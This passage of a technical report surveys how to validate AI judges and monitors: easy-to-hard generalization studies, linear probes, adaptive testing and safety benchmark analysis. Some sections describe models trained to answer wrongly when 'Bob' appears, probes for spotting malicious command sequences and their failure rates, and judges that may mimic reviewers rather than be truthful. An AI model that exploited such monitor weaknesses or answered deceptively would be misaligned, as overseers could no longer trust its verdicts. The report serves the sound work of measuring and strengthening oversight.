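Competent solvers often reach different answers to a faulty question, each for sensible reasons. In one math problem from Land and Bikel's audit, the first paid hour of a carriage ride costs $15 and "each hour after that is twice the cost". For three paid hours, the total is $75 if each later hour costs $30, and $105 if the price keeps doubling. The answer key gives $75, but most models chose $105. Rewording the question so that it has only one possible reading would show whether the models can do the arithmetic. If people still disagreed after the rewording, the question might be contested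 rather than faulty, in which case no key could settle it.

An expert has to solve the problem again for each remaining disagreement, preferably without seeing the judge's verdict or the existing label. The expert should also recheck a random sample of items on which the judge and the label agree. Suppose that 10 of 100 hard items have wrong labels and the judge makes the same mistake on 4 of them. Rechecking only the disagreements would correct at most 6 labels, all in the judge's favor, and the 4 shared mistakes would still count as correct verdicts.

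## Training on easy items and testing on difficult ones

Rechecking disputed labels requires experts, so developers would much rather label easy cases and rely on the judge's skill transferring to hard ones. Researchers can check whether that skill carries over by training a model only on easy items, then testing it on difficult items that experts have already labeled.

An evaluator wants to predict a finished judge's record on difficult items from its record on easy ones, which is slightly different from what the training experiments test. In those experiments, nearly every model does well on the easy items it learned from, so they can't show how much better a judge with a good easy record does on difficult items than one with a poor record. A model may also do well on difficult items because it could already do them before the training, so researchers also need to test a copy without that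 training.

Validating a judge on easy items assumes that whatever makes it right on those items also works on difficult ones. The experiments still matter to the evaluator because they test this assumption. They can also show how often, when two possible judges would give the same answers on every easy case, training produces the one that does better on difficult cases.

### Two hopeful results from 2024

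Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, mainly tested Llama 2 70B on science, math and general-knowledge questions. They sorted the questions by six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, expert rating and the number of reasoning steps, and by one measure based on models' errors. In one version of the experiment, the model saw eight or ten questions with answers in its prompt. In others, the researchers trained it on 160. They then tested it on hard questions and calculated the share of the benefit of hard training data that easy data had provided:

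supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Untrained) / (Hard − Untrained).

Training on easy questions usually produced 70% to 100% of the improvement in accuracy on hard questions that training on hard questions produced. This share fell when the gap in difficulty between the training and test questions was very large. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade examples produced 74% of the improvement, and training on third-grade examples produced 57%.

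Hase and colleagues think the easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, without teaching it new skills. They could not rule out that the model had seen some of the test questions before. They also needed hard questions that people had labeled reliably, so they could not tell a truthful model from one that simulated the experts. Their measure is also relative, so a model can recover 100% of the gap and still get most hard questions wrong.

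Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained evaluators, which makes their study closer to the case of an AI judge. The evaluators were reward models, which score answers, and most scored each step of a solution. The researchers trained them only on easy competition math problems, those rated 1 to 3 on a difficulty scale of 1 to 5, then used them to choose among solutions to problems of every level. A vote among 1,024 solutions per problem, weighted by the evaluator's scores, got 52.5% of the test problems right, while a plain majority vote among 256 solutions got 43 to 46%. The evaluator's advantage over plain voting was larger on the harder problems.

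They also used the evaluator to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their best small model reached 34.0% overall, compared with 33.0% for the previous best, which had used training problems from all five levels. But most of the improvement was on easy problems. In one set of runs, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on levels 4 and 5. That is about seven more of the roughly 260 hard problems in the test, which could easily be luck. In another set of runs, accuracy on the hard problems started at 14.9%. After training that included hard problems scored only by the evaluator, it rose to 16.0% with one learning method and fell to 10.7% with another.

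An evaluator trained on easy items also helped with programming. Sun and colleagues trained one on introductory problems and had it pick the best of 16 programs. The share of interview-level problems solved completely rose from 3.3% with a single attempt to 10.7%, and the share of competition problems rose from 0% to 3%.

An evaluator can be useful in this way without being accurate. Suppose 20% of the solutions to a hard problem are correct, and the evaluator accepts 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Among the solutions it accepts, 30% are correct. That increase from 20% to 30% helps someone who can generate many solutions, but a judge whose approvals are wrong 70% of the time is no use as an overseer. Sun and colleagues measured how much the evaluator improved the final answers, not how often its verdicts were right.

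### Reward models across 69 shifts

In an earlier study, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) showed that good transfer to difficult items can be misleading. They trained reward models to pick which of two responses better follows an instruction, then tested them on a different kind of instruction. They used 69 pairs of training and test sets, six of which went from easy to hard.

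After training on easy pattern puzzles, LLaMA 30B chose correctly on 75% of much harder ones, where guessing would give 50%. For other pairs, the study measures the gain over always picking the response that is more predictable to the model, a rule that needs no training. It divides this gain by the accuracy the model could reach when trained on the test task itself. The resulting ratio was 0.18 for easy to hard general instructions and −0.06 for easy to hard programming problems, where the easy training did slightly worse than the rule. Clymer and colleagues list both pairs among their 15 most challenging, so these are probably among the worse easy-to-hard results.

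The reward models did much worse on test sets designed to reveal what they had learned. One set asked for deliberately wrong answers. A reward model trained on programming problems chose the response that followed this instruction only 42% of the time, although the same model could reach 95% when trained on such instructions. Across all the test sets, LLaMA 30B chose the right response 66% of the time, but it made the same choice as the predictability rule 70% of the time. It may have learned to favor responses that resemble ordinary internet text, which on most easy items also follow the instruction.

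Accuracy on familiar items was also a poor guide to which training method to trust. The standard method, which adjusts a small set of added weights, was right 94% of the time when the training and test items were of the same kind, but its average gain on the 15 challenging pairs was 4%. A method that reads the verdict from the model's internal activity was right 86% of the time on familiar items but gained 12% on the challenging pairs.

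Adding a few examples from the test task sometimes fixed the problem, but not always. In one case, the reward model stopped favoring responses that echoed the user's views once 6 of its 650 training examples came from the test task. In another, the better response was always the shorter one in the original training data and the longer one in the test. The reward model kept making mistakes even when 10% of its training examples contradicted the rule that shorter is better.

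### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that earlier results depended on human ideas of difficulty. They used the Rasch model to estimate how difficult each question was for language models, based on which questions each model got right. They did this for six datasets covering school science, math, professional knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, with answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each dataset. Newer models not used in the estimates also did worse as the estimated difficulty rose, which suggests that the estimates were sound.

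They divided each dataset into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They then trained a model on one bin, tested it on the other nine and compared it with an untrained copy. They repeated this for every bin and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Training helped most on neighboring difficulty bins and less as the gap in difficulty grew. At large gaps, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained copy. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic and professional fields, training on the easiest bin helped with other easy bins, but results worsened quickly from the sixth bin onward. Training on hard items also had limited benefits for easy ones. On one set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins made models worse at easy questions, so an evaluator who has hard items should still keep some easy ones.

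On grade-school math, training on one bin transferred moderately well to another for the Qwen models, but mostly did not for the Llama models. On school science, training on any bin made almost no difference to results on the others. Kordi and colleagues left out each model's results on its own training bin, because it had been trained on those questions. So we can't tell whether the science training failed to transfer or taught the models nothing new.

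The estimates also correlated only weakly with human measures of difficulty. The highest correlation was 0.56, with answer length on competition math problems. The correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on grade-school math but −0.08 on competition math. Many other correlations were close to zero or negative. Hase and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy fell as questions got harder by each of their human measures. These findings can both be true, because average accuracy may fall from one school grade to the next even if it varies much more between questions within each grade.

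### Why the results differ

If human and model difficulty are only weakly related, items that differ widely in difficulty for humans may differ little for models. Suppose the two measures are jointly normal, and we train a model on the easiest 30% of items by the human measure and test it on the hardest 30%. The table compares this split with Kordi and colleagues' bins.

| Training items and test items | Gap in average difficulty for models, in standard deviations |
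|---|---|
| Easiest and hardest 30% for people, correlation 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Easiest and hardest 30% for people, correlation 0.56 | 1.3 |
| Easiest and second-easiest tenth for models | 0.7 |
| Easiest and hardest tenth for models | 3.5 |

With a correlation of 0.3, going from easy to hard by human standards is no bigger a step for a model than going from the easiest bin to the next one. Kordi and colleagues also found good transfer over steps of that size. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with their model-based measure. But they compared only the easiest and hardest 30% on that measure, which is a smaller gap than between the easiest and hardest 10%.

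The studies also use different measures. Suppose a model gets 60% of hard questions right without training and 61% after training on either easy or hard data. Hase and colleagues would report that easy data recovered 100% of the gap between no training and training on hard data, while Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of one percentage point. The first figure is useful for deciding which data to collect, but the 61% accuracy matters more than either figure when deciding whether to trust the model on hard questions.

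Training sometimes made Kordi and colleagues' models worse, which different yardsticks can't explain but the training method might. They used plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, and made five passes through each bin. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods on problems that can be drawn as graphs. After training on small problems, models improved on larger ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and a form of reinforcement learning worked best. But almost nothing transferred when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, and training sometimes made the results worse. A judge might therefore handle a longer version of a familiar case but fail on an equally simple case that looks different.

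Hard training data is not always better, because its labels may be wrong more often. Hase and colleagues found that easy data could be the better choice if 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found something similar for the difficulty of verifying answers, as distinct from the difficulty of finding them. When a rule-based checker supplied the rewards, models scored 39.6 after training on easy-to-verify problems and 35.7 after training on hard-to-verify ones. When a language model supplied the rewards, the hard-to-verify problems gave the better result, 43.4 against 41.2. Training on a mixture may be safest, since in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models trained only on grade-school math or only on extremely hard problems generally did worse than models trained on a wide range.

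Kordi and colleagues tested models on answering questions, not on judging answers. Sun and colleagues argue that evaluators transfer better from easy items to hard ones because checking a solution is easier than finding one. If so, judges may be less limited than the ten-bin results suggest. But the two skills are related, since judges were much worse at marking answers to the accounting questions they could not answer themselves. To settle this, researchers could sort items by how difficult models find them, train a judge on the easiest bin and measure its accuracy on each of the others.

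### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

Some recent work has tested evaluators on new collections of items instead of harder ones. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small reward model on human preferences, used it to label more data, and trained a larger model on those labels. The larger model often did better than the small one on new items from the same collection. The researchers then tested both models on other collections that also covered helpfulness or harmlessness but had different prompts and raters.

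The improvement often failed to carry over. Le and colleagues got better results by keeping the larger model's internal representations close to their original state during training, but one model that scored 0.33 percentage points above its teacher on a familiar collection of helpfulness ratings still scored 2.61 points below it on another. An evaluator who tested the model only on the familiar collection would have replaced the teacher with a judge that did worse on the other.

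Their results also show why reporting only the share of a gap recovered is risky. By a measure similar to Hase and colleagues', one larger model recovered 1,537.5% of the gap between its teacher and a model trained on human labels, which is possible only if the gap was tiny. On another collection about harmlessness, the same model did slightly worse than its teacher.

### From comparing numbers to spotting malicious commands

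Researchers can also look for a verdict inside a model with a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether a statement is true. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested probes on models trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained only on easy examples without "Bob" still identified many of the right answers to hard questions with "Bob", and did only slightly worse than probes trained on examples of every difficulty. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the test on a different type of model and got similar results. This is encouraging because the probes tracked the answer the model had computed internally, even when its output was different.

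Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe harder tests of such methods in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. They trained a probe on labeled statements that one number is larger than another, then used it on much harder tasks. They also tested methods that need no labels. The accompanying paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gives the detailed results.

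One task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. The score was the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe trained on number comparisons scored 0.87, even though the two tasks have little in common. When at least 99% of the available examples were safe, as they might be in practice, no other method without labels for the task scored above 0.75. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, the probe scored only 0.67. Another method without such labels reached 0.75 with that model when half the examples were malicious, so the probe missed useful information in the model.

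Even an AUROC of 0.87 is not very high for an overseer. If the scores for safe and malicious sequences are normally distributed with equal spread, a probe with that AUROC would catch about 48% of malicious sequences when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. With an AUROC of 0.67, it would catch about 15%.

Another test used pairs of solutions to grade-school math problems, one correct and one incorrect. When the prompt mentioned that someone agreed with one of them, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. In a third test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Except for one kind of ensemble, every method without labels for the task, including the probe trained on number comparisons, followed the statements' political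 leaning more closely than their factual accuracy.

The last test mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. An ideal method would give the math solutions very high or very low scores and the opinions scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the math solutions. If a method were equally decisive about both, the share would be about half. It was below 60% for every method that had no labels for the task, although some of them ranked correct math solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. One method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct, and an evaluator who had validated it only on math problems would have had no warning of this.

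## Adaptive tests: choosing the next case to put to a judge

Labels for hard cases are expensive, so an evaluator should use them where they reveal the most about the judge. An adaptive test does this by choosing each item based on the judge's earlier verdicts. Examiners have given people adaptive tests for decades, and researchers have recently tried them on language models.

### Five steps of an adaptive test

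The evaluator first needs a bank of items whose difficulty and discrimination are known, usually from the answers of many other test-takers. The test starts from a rough estimate of the judge's ability, typically the middle of the scale, and gives the judge the unused item that would provide the most information about a judge of that ability. Each verdict updates the estimate, which is then used to choose the next item. The test stops when the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

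Suppose the code-reviewing judge now has to point out the flaw in each change. It can rarely do that by guessing, so the floor of 0.5 disappears. Every item has a discrimination of 1, and the bank has items at every half unit of difficulty from −3 to 4. Before the test, the evaluator's estimate is 0 with a standard deviation of 2. After each verdict, the most probable ability is the θ that solves

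θ/4 = Σ(x − P),

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, P is the chance of passing at that θ, and 4 is the square of the initial standard deviation.

| Step | Estimate before | Item's difficulty | Result | New estimate | Standard error | Easy items (b = −3) worth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Pass | 1.04 | 1.50 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1 | Pass | 1.80 | 1.31 | 15 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 2 | Pass | 2.52 | 1.19 | 31 |
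| 4 | 2.52 | 2.5 | Fail | 2.01 | 0.98 | 63 |
| 5 | 2.01 | 2 | Pass | 2.41 | 0.91 | 38 |

This judge would pass the easy items, but the test doesn't include them. If the evaluator had started from the same estimate and the judge had passed 200 easy items, the standard error would still be 1.04, so the five chosen items are more informative.

But five items are not enough for a precise estimate. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 would take 44 items, even if each one matched the judge's ability perfectly. Items with a discrimination of 2 would reduce that to 11. If the judge only had to say "safe" or "unsafe", as in the original example, lucky guesses would raise the number from 44 to about 120.

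### Shorter tests of ability

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used this procedure to follow six language models through training. They estimated the item parameters of six benchmarks from the results of 102 other models. To see whether a short test measured something beyond its own questions, they compared each model's rank on one benchmark with its rank on another that tests a similar skill. The table shows the average distance between the two ranks, so lower is better.

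| Items | Random items, scored by accuracy | Random items, scored by ability | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

More than half of the improvement came from replacing the percentage of right answers with an ability estimate, which an evaluator can do without an adaptive test. Choosing the items adaptively mainly made the results steadier. With 100 items, a measure of how much scores varied between successive stages of training fell from 17.8 to 6.1.

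In one run, Hofmann and colleagues stopped testing once the standard error was smaller than the typical gap between neighboring models on a public leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and over 80 midway through.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, a system that works with finished models and a much larger collection of results, from more than 3,000 models. Before the test begins, ATLAS removes every item with more than 95% correct answers. It then picks each item at random from the five most informative, so that it doesn't keep using the same few, and asks at least 30 items in total.

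On HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning test with a bank of 5,600 items, ATLAS needed 41. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. On WinoGrande, another commonsense test, ATLAS used 70 items, and its error was 0.155, compared with 0.167 for the random items. When the estimates are converted back into percentages of right answers, ATLAS is only slightly more accurate. On three benchmarks, it was off by 2.0 to 4.8 percentage points and the random items by 2.1 to 4.9. For an evaluator who only wants the benchmark score, ATLAS uses 30 to 59 fewer items than the random sample of 100 but isn't much more accurate.

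Li and colleagues also report that 23 to 31% of models moved by more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. Ten places is a small move among more than 3,000 models, and the correlation between the two scores was at least 0.96. Both rankings used the whole bank, so the moves come from the scoring. They seem to be improvements, because when the researchers split WinoGrande's items at random into two halves, the ability rankings from the halves had a correlation of 0.981, compared with 0.943 for the accuracy rankings.

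### Six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues applied Hofmann and colleagues' method to safety benchmarks, where a "pass" is a safe response, in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026). They repeatedly set aside ten models, estimated the item parameters from the rest, and checked how well a short test ranked the ten. The table gives the rank correlation with the full benchmark at the test size where the adaptive test first reached 0.90. For SafetyBench, the adaptive test had not reached 0.90 when the researchers stopped, so the table gives the correlation at that size.

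| Benchmark | Items used | Adaptive test | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | Over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Using six items instead of 5,694 greatly shortens the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise predicted models' scores on safety benchmarks from 1 to 3% of the questions. But a rank correlation of 0.90 is a loose standard for ten models. If a test swapped first with second, third with fourth, and so on, the correlation would still be 0.94. A test that meets this standard can separate safe models from unsafe ones, but it can't be trusted to pick the better of two similar models.

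The adaptive test had no advantage on HarmBench and was clearly worse than random selection on SafetyBench. The problem on SafetyBench must be the items the test chose, not the scoring, because random items scored by ability also reached 0.97. Only 29 models had taken SafetyBench, which left 19 for estimating the discrimination of more than 11,000 items. With so few models, some items will look highly discriminating by chance, and an adaptive test selects those items. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often look unlike the human test data for which the standard estimation methods were designed.

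SafetyBench also covers seven categories of safety, and the most discriminating items may come mostly from a few of them. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait. A model can refuse direct requests for harmful help and still follow malicious instructions hidden in a document.

Ability estimates can also separate models whose raw scores are close together. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models that scored 95.7% and 99.9% were almost five units apart. The second failed one item in 1,000, so its exact place on the scale depends heavily on that one failure, which could be a slip or a wrong label.

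### What the savings cost

An adaptive test needs each answer before it can choose the next item, so it can't run all its items at once. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, lists this delay among the main drawbacks of adaptive testing. Different models also get different items, which makes results harder to compare and reproduce, and the chosen items may no longer represent the benchmark. The survey found no proportion of items that is always safe to drop. When new models differ greatly from the earlier ones, random sampling can do about as well as more elaborate methods.

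Building the bank also takes a lot of work, since many models have to answer every item first. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) estimate that their adaptive test saves more work than it took to set up only after about 70 model evaluations on the same dataset. Someone choosing a single judge for a single task would do better to label some hard items and use all of them.

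Their method is still useful for someone who regularly compares judges, because it handles graded scores as well as passes and failures. It stops testing a model once its place in the ranking is clear, and uses the remaining items to compare close competitors. If it still can't separate two models when the budget runs out, it can report a tie. Using 2% of the full evaluation budget, it reached a Kendall correlation of 0.75 with the true ranking, 0.13 higher than random sampling. Without ties, this is equivalent to ordering about 88% of pairs correctly instead of 81%. Of the pairs it ranked with high confidence, 99% were in the right order.

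### A bank for testing judges

All these studies tested how well models answer questions. Judging an answer can be easier than finding one, so a bank of test cases for judges would have to be built from judges' verdicts.

The bank also needs difficult items. Suppose the hardest item in our example had a difficulty of −1. The test would keep choosing items at that level, and each would give only 0.045 units of information about a judge with an ability of 2. It would take about 240 of them to bring the standard error down to 0.3. An adaptive test can at least reveal this problem, because the standard error would hardly fall, whereas the percentage of agreement on the same items would look excellent.

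Those difficult items need trustworthy labels, because a short test has few other verdicts to outweigh a mistake. If a wrong label on the fifth item in our run had turned the judge's correct verdict into a failure, the final estimate would have been 1.62 instead of 2.41. Hofmann and colleagues found that their test largely avoided mislabeled items. On MMLU, 100 random items contained 0.75 known errors on average, compared with 0.01 in 100 adaptively chosen items. Mislabeled items tend to have low discrimination, so the test rarely picks them. But if strong models make the same mistake as the people who wrote the key, the item appears to separate strong models from weak ones very well, and the test will tend to pick it.

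The same preference can remove items that an evaluator needs. One example is the planted flaws that most reviewers miss, which could distinguish a truthful judge from one that predicts what reviewers would say. If success on those items has little to do with success on the rest of the bank, their discrimination will be low and the test will skip them. ATLAS deletes items whose results correlate at less than 0.1 with the total score. An evaluator should therefore give items like the planted flaws to every judge, outside the adaptive part.

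A new judge may also be better than all the models used to build the bank. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items none of those models could solve all get nearly the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model reaches those items quickly, and their difficulty estimates don't show which are harder. Li and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem on ARC, a set of science questions. They estimated the item parameters from models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. Those later models were probably much closer to the earlier ones than a judge from late 2026 would be, so an evaluator should update the bank with recent judges.

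A short test can, at best, reproduce the result of the long one. Balkır and colleagues explicitly assume that the benchmark measures something the evaluator cares about. The six AIR-Bench items reproduce a ranking on AIR-Bench, and if that ranking doesn't predict how models behave in use, the six items won't either. Hofmann and colleagues go a little further by comparing benchmarks, but this only relates one set of test questions to another. Finding out whether a judge's test result predicts its work as an overseer requires checking a sample of the verdicts it gives in that role.

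### Questions near a dividing line

The same procedure can locate a judge's position on contested cases. Suppose the judge accepts or rejects chatbot replies, and the bank records how strict a judge must be to reject each one. The test follows an accepted reply with a more objectionable one and a rejected reply with a milder one, which narrows down the point where the judge's verdict flips. A bank of replies that nearly everyone accepts would be useless for this, just as unanimous cases were for placing Supreme Court justices.

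When a bank has too few items near the judge's dividing line, a language model can write more. *Raising the Bar* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2024) introduces GETA, which does this for social bias, ethics and toxicity. The researchers started with 15,000 items from 12 datasets and trained a small Llama model to write new items of a requested difficulty. In each of ten rounds, the Llama model wrote 100 items aimed at one model's estimated limit. All eight models in the study answered them, and GETA used the answers to estimate each item's actual difficulty. It kept the ten items closest to the target and trained the Llama model further on those that missed it by a wide margin.

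The test used about 150 items per model. Its results matched public safety leaderboards and other test items better than an ordinary adaptive test did, with an average correlation of 0.88 against 0.76 (rescaled to run from 0 to 1). Most of that gain came from a better way of estimating abilities and item parameters, which reached 0.86 even with a fixed bank. The comparison also covered only eight models, which is very few for comparing correlations.

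GETA scores each model's conformity to human values, so it treats contested questions as difficult ones. One generated item describes a woman telling a shirtless boy that he looks handsome, and asks which virtue or vice this shows. GPT-3.5 gave four different answers, including "Appropriateness" and "Innocuous", and its estimated conformity fell. The right answer is unclear. An item can look difficult because it takes moral insight or because it is vague, and an item writer rewarded for high difficulty may produce either kind.

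AdAEM, by Duan, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *AdAEM*, avoids right answers altogether. It looks for questions on which models express different values. If p_i gives the probabilities that model i expresses each value in its answer, and p̄ is the average over K models, the main part of a question's score is, with equal weights,

D = (1/K) Σ KL(p_i ‖ p̄),

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If two models appeal to security in 90% and 80% of their answers, D is 0.010. If they do so in 90% and 10%, D is 0.37, or 37 times as much. A second term rewards questions that don't push every model toward the same value. The search starts from general topics, such as overwork or renewable energy, and returns more often to topics that have produced high scores, while still trying neglected ones. Cheap models help refine the questions and stronger ones score them.

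The result is a set of 12,310 questions, which Duan and colleagues used to compare 16 models on ten basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. They extract the reasons a model gives, identify the values behind them, and report how often the model expresses a value more strongly than the other models.

This suits contested cases better, but the scores are relative, so they would not reveal it if all 16 models gave too little weight to tradition. Questions selected because models disagree on them will also make the models look more different than they are on ordinary questions. AdAEM counts the values a model mentions regardless of whether it supports or opposes the proposal. As the kidney cases showed, judges can give weight to the same values and still reach opposite verdicts, so someone appointing a judge would need to record the verdicts as well.

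No test can show which positions are acceptable, so the people responsible for the judge should agree on a range beforehand and then ask for verdicts until the judge's position is clearly inside or outside it. With the discrimination of 1.5 from the Supreme Court example, about 30 well-matched cases would locate a judge to within half a unit either way.

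## Eight safety benchmarks: how many traits, and can the answers be believed

An adaptive test gives a judge a single score, which is useful only if the items measure one trait and the judge answers them as it would answer real cases. Some of the closest checks of both conditions come from safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, collected answers from 192 language models on eight such benchmarks, which together had 5,067 usable items.

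The models in this study responded to requests and questions rather than acting as judges. They passed an item if they behaved as the benchmark requires, for example by refusing to help with a crime. The correlations between traits may therefore differ for judges. But evaluators can use the same methods on judges, and they may find that "good judgment" covers several separate traits, as "safety" does.

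### Three traits, or at least two

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with the two-parameter model. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score on every item, to look for a few underlying traits that could produce the correlations between benchmarks. One trait explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

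| Trait | Benchmarks | What scores the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Text matching |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and models' ability estimates on the two correlate at 0.89. If a model is 1.5 standard deviations above average on one, we would expect it to score about 1.3 above average on the other. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlation with the other two is about −0.7. The same model would probably be about one standard deviation below average on OR-Bench-Hard.

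The correlation between refusal strictness and contextual harm is 0.65, so each accounts for about 42% of the variation in the other. The correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness is 0.01, the value at which the evaluator learned nothing in the two-trait calculation. Individual benchmarks can still be correlated when the traits they measure are not. For example, AHB, another refusal benchmark, has a correlation of −0.56 with TruthfulQA.

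No scoring method in the table appears in more than one group, so differences between scorers may account for some of the separation between traits. Scoring matters a lot on some of these benchmarks. When the researchers collected responses from the same models again, the typical model's results changed on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items but on 25% of TruthfulQA items, where a small change in wording can move a response across the passing threshold. Rescoring all eight benchmarks with a single judge would help show how many of the traits reflect the models rather than the scoring.

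The number of traits is also uncertain. When the researchers fitted a statistical model to the individual answers, adding a second trait improved predictions for held-out models about twice as much as adding a third, and by one criterion, just two traits were best. The researchers consider only the lower bound of two traits well established.

Averaging scores that point in opposite directions can hide what they measure. When scores from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard were simply averaged, 25 chosen items reproduced the ranking of models with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that all three benchmarks measured strictness, raised the correlation to 0.96. A judge's overall agreement rate can have the same problem. If a judge becomes stricter, it will catch more harmful replies but also reject more harmless ones, so its agreement rate on a mixed sample may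 hardly change.

A short test can predict the full score on a single benchmark well. About ten adaptively chosen items predicted full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

### Why a new model may break the pattern

A correlation between two traits across existing models doesn't show that changing one trait will change the other. Models that refuse more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones because many developers train for refusal in similar ways. A developer who trained a model to tell the two kinds of request apart could produce one that refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones.

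The sample is also less varied than its size suggests. Of the 192 models, 36 come from Alibaba's Qwen family, and many others are versions of one another. A judge built in a new way may not resemble any of them.

This matters especially for a judge fine-tuned on easy cases. Suppose that, among ordinary language models, skill on easy cases and skill on hard cases have a correlation of 0.65 because both depend on general ability. Fine-tuning can raise skill on easy cases without raising general ability, and an evaluator who relied on that correlation would then overestimate the judge's skill on hard cases. The evaluator should instead measure the correlation on judges trained in the same way.

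### One benchmark can also mix several behaviors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assume that each benchmark measures one thing. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an audit of HELM Safety, Stanford's safety leaderboard. Four of the leaderboard's datasets might measure how consistently a model refuses harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92 and 94%, so the scores hardly distinguished the models. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, varied enough for a detailed analysis, which covered 81 models and 398 items.

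HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them using either one ability for all items or a separate ability for each of the three types. The best single-ability model gave the actual outcomes a geometric average probability of 72%, compared with 77% for the three-ability model (both converted from the study's error scores).

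The abilities for direct requests and scenarios had a correlation of 0.79, while the ability for copyright items had correlations of 0.45 and 0.60 with them. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorized it. Even without the copyright items, separating direct requests from scenarios improved predictions slightly, but one score for both may be good enough for many purposes.

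### Items that work differently for two groups

If one group of models passes an item more often than another, the second group may just be less able. The gap is differential item functioning only if it remains between equally able models from the two groups.

Suppose group A has 15 strong and 5 weak models, and group B has 5 strong and 15 weak ones. In both groups, 80% of strong models and 40% of weak ones pass an item. Group A passes the item 70% of the time and group B 50%, but there is no differential item functioning, because models of equal ability do equally well in both groups. If instead strong models passed 80% of the time in group A and 40% in group B, passing the item would depend on something besides the ability used to match the models.

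Stewart and colleagues sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by overall refusal ability and compared the two developers within each band. They flagged 13 of the 398 items as differing between developers, using a cutoff strict enough that they would rarely flag even one item if there were no real differences. When they matched models separately on direct requests, scenarios and copyright, only one flag remained. Most of the apparent differences between developers could therefore come from combining different behaviors in one score.

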